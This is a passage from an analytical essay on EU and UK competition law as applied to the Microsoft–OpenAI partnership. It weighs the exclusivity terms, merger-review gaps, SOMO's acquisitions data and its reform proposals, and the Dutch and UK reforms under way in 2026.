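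The CMA's findings support one of the signatories' premises, because an exclusive contract does more damage when its holder is already powerful and customers cannot easily leave. They do not show that the OpenAI contract caused any of the problems the CMA found. Amazon, Microsoft's main rival, also had such a large share that losing OpenAI's business is unlikely to have left it unable to compete.

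### What happened when the exclusivity ended

Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in stages, and OpenAI took on other suppliers as the terms allowed, including the Amazon and Google deals that Foley mentions. If OpenAI had wanted to use only Azure, ending the exclusivity would have changed little. Some of the new contracts must reflect OpenAI's growth, since it came to need more computing power than any one company could easily supply, but that also suggests the restriction would have hindered OpenAI more the longer it lasted.

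It is harder to show that the restriction weakened other cloud providers. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic while OpenAI was tied to Microsoft. SOMO's own study reports, based on internal documents the CMA had seen, that AI platform revenue was growing rapidly at Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The evidence is more consistent with the contract limiting OpenAI's choices than with it shutting rivals out of the cloud market.

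Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models had a more visible effect on customers. Microsoft loosened the rules on OpenAI's own computing in January 2025, but the terms covering OpenAI's API stayed in place until April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reported that the April change cleared the way for OpenAI's models to run on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models. Microsoft's shares fell by about 3% on the news, and those of Amazon and Google's parent rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. These price movements are weak evidence that investors valued the exclusivity, because the companies announced other financial terms the same day.

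In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's own executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour, asking US regulators to review the contract and running a public campaign, according to Reuters' *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*. One source of tension was Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI wanted to buy. Microsoft had rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property but sold a competing coding product, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Discussed Accusing Microsoft of Anticompetitive Behavior* (2025). The signatories had described this conflict of interest in January 2024. But OpenAI was negotiating its reorganisation with Microsoft at the time, so the threat of a complaint was useful whether or not the complaint was sound.

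At a meeting on 24 September 2025, OpenAI asked EU competition officials to prevent large platforms from locking in customers and raised concerns about Google and Apple as well as Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025).

The most important new evidence concerns Microsoft's own research. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence independently and had capped the size of the models it could train. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the cap "a big limitation". This evidence supports the signatories' theory much better than Cortana does, because Microsoft had agreed by contract to stay out of part of the market.

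The signatories asked whether OpenAI had promised not to compete with Microsoft, but this restriction bound Microsoft and presumably protected OpenAI. Article 101 covers this kind of term, in which one developer agrees not to build what another is building. The companies could have argued that OpenAI would not have shared its technology with such a powerful potential competitor without some protection.

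The restriction ended in late 2025, and Microsoft announced seven models of its own in June 2026, according to Suleyman (2026) in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that by July Microsoft was using its own models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps. In August and September it trained a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, in 38 days on about 16,000 Nvidia chips. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that Suleyman told staff the model outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the computing power.

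These models show that the partnership did not permanently remove Microsoft as a competitor. They also suggest that the contract held back a company capable of competing. The length of the delay is uncertain, because Microsoft kept developing its small Phi models throughout and might have taken longer to build a large one without several years of access to OpenAI's technology.

Of these concerns, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology is the one the new terms affect least. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report based on a *Business Insider* story, quotes Suleyman as saying that the comparison of MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's models drew on technical information Microsoft holds about them. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032, so it can draw on OpenAI's technology for six more years while selling competing models.

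## The gap in merger law and SOMO's proposals

SOMO has backed two arguments about EU merger law that seem to contradict each other. The joint submission of January 2024 argues that Microsoft's hold over OpenAI amounts to decisive influence, so the EU Merger Regulation already applies. SOMO's article on generative AI, published later that year, argues that the Regulation "falls short because the decisive influence test does not capture minority shareholdings".

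It is consistent to argue that the Commission should use merger law if it covers the deal and that the EU should change the law if it doesn't, but the two arguments depend on different facts. The claim that the law applies needs evidence of lasting decisive influence. The case for changing the law doesn't need that evidence, but it has to show that weaker influence can still harm competition and that Articles 101 and 102 do not deal with the harm well enough. The Commission's finding of no lasting control therefore weakened the first argument and made the second more relevant.

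SOMO describes the gap too broadly. The EU test misses investors whose influence is real but not decisive, but it does capture some minority shareholders. Groza and Oudin, in *Big Tech-Small AI Partnerships*, cite the Sollac/BAMESA case, in which the Commission found that a shareholder with 30% had control, partly because the shareholder supplied key inputs. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's most important input, but its 49% interest carried no governance rights.

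### How deals escape review

Even a deal that transfers control can escape EU merger review if the target's turnover is too low, as happened when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024. In the policy brief *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, Commission officials Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024) explain that the Commission regarded the hiring as a merger because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position. But the deal fell below the EU turnover thresholds. Several countries had asked the Commission to review it anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Illumina case that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

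An investor can also build up influence in steps. Digital Merger Watch, a network of campaign and research groups with a page on SOMO's website, gives the example of the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo in *DMW’s Contribution to Merger Guidelines Review Public Consultation* (2025). It says Delivery Hero's minority stake in Glovo helped the two run a cartel before the stake grew into decisive influence. The Commission fined them €329m under the rules on anti-competitive agreements, but only after the conduct had happened.

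Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, sees a similar pattern in AI. Since late 2023, authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies and found nearly all of them outside merger law. Vaithyanathan argues that Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI changed repeatedly without ever crossing the threshold for control. This argument fits the years to 2023 well, but it fits the later changes less well because Microsoft gained a formal shareholding while giving up most of its exclusive rights.

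### Minority stakes under four sets of rules

SOMO wants the Commission to be able to examine partnerships, as authorities in Germany, Austria, the UK and the United States can. Germany and Austria set a fixed shareholding threshold in their competition statutes, while the UK test depends on influence. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* sets out the UK's further conditions.

| | Minority stakes that can count as a merger | Further condition |
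|---|---|---|
| EU | A stake that gives lasting decisive influence | Turnover thresholds |
| Germany | 25% of the capital or votes, or any link that gives material competitive influence | Turnover, or a high deal value and substantial activity in Germany |
| Austria | 25% of the shares | Turnover, or a high deal value and significant activity in Austria |
| UK | Any stake or link that gives material influence | A turnover test, a combined 25% share of supply, or a "hybrid" test |

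US law is broader still. Groza and Oudin note that it covers any purchase of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, without requiring proof of control.

Lower thresholds, however, did not lead to a full review of the Microsoft–OpenAI deal. OpenAI had too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained its influence, and the CMA ran out of time to challenge the influence Microsoft had acquired in 2019. If the EU copied either system, it would have to decide how to treat a start-up with no sales and whether growing influence should restart the deadline.

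A flexible deadline also creates uncertainty. In its review of Google's partnership with Anthropic, the CMA argued that an unpublished side letter had restarted the four-month period, although the main investments had been public for much longer. The law firm Weil warned that partners in other deals could face the same uncertainty.

### What the acquisitions tracker counts

SOMO's evidence that too many deals go unexamined comes from its database of purchases by Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. SOMO's *Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days* counts at least 191 acquisitions between 1 January 2019 and 1 January 2025. The companies did not notify the Commission of 184 of them. SOMO says authorities prevented only two deals in that period: the CMA blocked Meta's purchase of the image library Giphy, and Amazon abandoned its bid for the robot maker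 iRobot after the Commission objected.

The rate in the title is accurate as an average, since 2,192 days divided by 191 acquisitions is about 11.5. But the five companies bought about 40 firms a year until 2022, then 13 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. SOMO attributes the slowdown to higher interest rates and tougher enforcement, especially in the United States. In SOMO's update, *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree*, Çavuş counts at least 25 more deals in 2025, or one every 15 days. Fifteen of them were in AI-related markets.

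The 2025 total consists of 19 deals that the companies reported under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes special duties on the largest digital platforms, and six from other databases. Some of the 19 were not outright purchases. In one, Google paid a reported $2.4bn to hire key staff from Windsurf and license its technology. The tracker leaves out most other deals of this kind, and most partnerships, because their terms are rarely public. It therefore gives little indication of how common arrangements like Microsoft's with OpenAI are.

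A deal that companies don't notify to the European Commission may still face a national review, as when a national authority made Meta sell Giphy. The lack of a review also doesn't show that a deal caused harm. Thresholds exist so that authorities can ignore small deals, and most of the 184 deals may not have needed more scrutiny than they got.

SOMO's main evidence of harm is that 67% of the 191 companies' websites had closed, announced their closure or begun redirecting visitors to the buyer. SOMO acknowledges that some of the companies' products survived inside the buyer's business. Five of the 25 companies acquired in 2025 had already stopped some or all of their services, which is stronger evidence but does not show that they would have done better alone.

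SOMO makes a stronger case against using turnover to measure a start-up's importance. Facebook did not have to notify its 2012 purchase of Instagram, which had no revenue. SOMO feared that Google's $32bn purchase of the security company Wiz would also avoid notification, because the subsidiary responsible for Wiz's sales in the UK and EU had a turnover of only £29m. Google did notify the Commission, and the purchase was the only one of the 25 deals from 2025 to go there.

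### Reviewing partnerships

SOMO's most relevant proposal is to let the Commission examine partnerships and minority investments that may harm competition. Its article does not specify a legal test, but the UK's material influence standard is an obvious model. In its later study, SOMO adds that authorities should consider whether partnerships are part of a wider strategy. The Commission could then review Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection together, even if each looked harmless alone.

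A test broad enough to catch Microsoft's influence would also catch many ordinary investments, as Vaithyanathan acknowledges. Some investors would drop out or demand better terms to make up for the delay, which would hurt start-ups. Copenhagen Economics' *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a paper funded by the technology industry group CCIA Europe, argues that partnerships give young companies money, technical support and specialised computing power. OpenAI needed all of these in 2019. Groza and Oudin add that a start-up that stays independent has stronger incentives to innovate than one absorbed by a larger company.

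The Copenhagen paper's industry funding is a reason for caution, but Kowalski and colleagues also think partnerships can help competition if they do not grant exclusive rights. Both sources identify exclusivity as a main risk. A narrower reform could therefore cover large minority investments only when they come with exclusive supply or licensing terms. It would have applied to Microsoft and OpenAI from the start without covering most venture capital investments.

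Article 101 already allows the Commission to challenge such terms. Merger review would also let it stop a deal, or change its terms, before the companies become hard to separate.

### Changing who has to prove what

Normally the Commission must show that a merger would harm competition. SOMO wants the law to presume that acquisitions by dominant companies are harmful unless the companies prove otherwise. It argues that these companies know their businesses better than any regulator does and can afford the analysis.

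Digital Merger Watch also wants the Commission to weigh the size of a possible harm along with its likelihood. Suppose an acquisition has a 30% chance of eliminating a rival worth €10bn to consumers, and a 70% chance of saving them €1bn. A test that blocks only deals more likely than not to cause harm would allow this one, even though the expected loss is €3bn and the expected gain only €0.7bn.

Nobody can reliably estimate such numbers for a young start-up. If neither side can prove its case, the presumption decides the outcome, and it would block useful deals along with harmful ones. Large technology companies also use acquisitions to enter each other's markets. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU’s Draft Merger Guidelines and the “Innovation Shield”* warns that making this harder could weaken competition between them.

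The proposal alone would have made no difference in the Microsoft–OpenAI case. A presumption helps the Commission only if it has the power to review a deal, and the Commission found that it did not have that power here.

### Rules for whole markets

A market investigation tool would avoid the question of control. It would let the Commission study a market that works badly and impose remedies without first finding a merger or an infringement. SOMO cites the UK and German systems as models and would also use the tool to examine the effects of past acquisitions. The tool suits problems that come from many contracts and investments combined. But a company could have to change its business without having broken any rule, and it would find it hard to know in advance which conduct could lead to remedies.

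SOMO also wants the Commission to apply the DMA to the dominant cloud providers and to consider adding AI foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. The DMA sets obligations in advance for companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", so it can take effect faster than a case about past conduct. However, as Vaithyanathan points out, it regulates gatekeepers' conduct and does not cover the minority stakes and computing agreements through which other firms come to depend on them. Applying it to Azure might help customers leave, but Microsoft would keep its stake in OpenAI. Adding foundation models could even bring OpenAI under the same obligations as Microsoft.

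SOMO's most drastic proposal, made in its 2025 study, is to limit the power of cloud companies through either utility-style regulation or structural separation. SOMO does not say exactly which businesses it would split. Vaithyanathan describes one version of separation that would bar cloud providers from competing in foundation models. A cloud company would then have no models of its own to favour over its customers'.

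Such a ban would also remove some of the strongest competitors from the market for AI models. Google would have to give up or spin off Gemini, and Microsoft its own new models. SOMO's milder demand, for common technical standards and easier switching between clouds, would reduce dependence with much less disruption, but it would not affect the companies' investments.

### Where reform stands in late 2026

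The EU has changed how it assesses mergers but not which deals count as mergers. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reported on 7 December that the Commission had adopted new guidelines for mergers notified after 1 January 2027. The guidelines include the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions and an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals involving start-ups and research projects. When the Commission published the draft in April, its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said "We don't change the regulation", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026). The control test and the turnover thresholds are therefore unchanged.

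The draft did move towards SOMO's position on two points. It largely excluded gatekeepers and market leaders from the shield, and it set out a theory of "entrenchment" for deals that help a dominant company keep rivals out. It also allowed non-controlling stakes above 5% to count as evidence of harm, according to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026). If Microsoft bought another AI developer outright, for example, the Commission could take Microsoft's stake in OpenAI into account, but the stake alone would still not be a merger it could review.

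The Netherlands is closer to filling the gap that the Inflection case exposed. Techzine's *Dutch regulator wants more power after EU decision on Microsoft* reported that the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, asked after that case for a "call-in" power over deals below the turnover thresholds. SOMO also supports such powers. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, doubted that every sector needed one, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Below‑threshold no longer means below‑risk*, but the lower house approved a bill in September 2026. Dagblad010's *Autoriteit kan ook kleinere overnames beoordelen door nieuwe wet* (2026) reported that the ACM could examine a deal if one party had a turnover of €50m, while companies would have to notify deals only if both had €75m. The Senate must still agree, and the ministry expects the law to take effect in 2027.

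Under the April version of the bill, the ACM would have four weeks to act after a deal became public or came to its attention, and could order companies to undo a completed deal, according to Clifford Chance's *Dutch Parliament Advances Bill Granting ACM Call‑In Powers for Below‑Threshold Mergers* (2026). The power could also allow the ACM to refer such deals to the European Commission again, because it now refers deals only if Dutch merger rules cover them. But the power applies to mergers that are too small to notify, so it would still not cover a partnership that does not transfer control.

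The UK plans to narrow the rules that SOMO held up as an example. A government consultation that closed on 31 March 2026 proposed writing tighter tests into law, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*. The CMA would have to judge material influence and de facto control from a closed list of factors. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* gives a shareholding of at least 15% and board representation as examples of such factors.

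The list's effect on AI partnerships depends largely on whether it includes supply contracts. In its review of Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, the CMA reasoned that an exclusive contract locking in an AI developer could be enough for material influence, according to Weil. If the final list leaves such contracts out, a company could tie an AI developer to its cloud without giving the CMA grounds for a merger review, provided it took few shares and no board seat. The government has said it will legislate "as soon as Parliamentary time allows", according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*.
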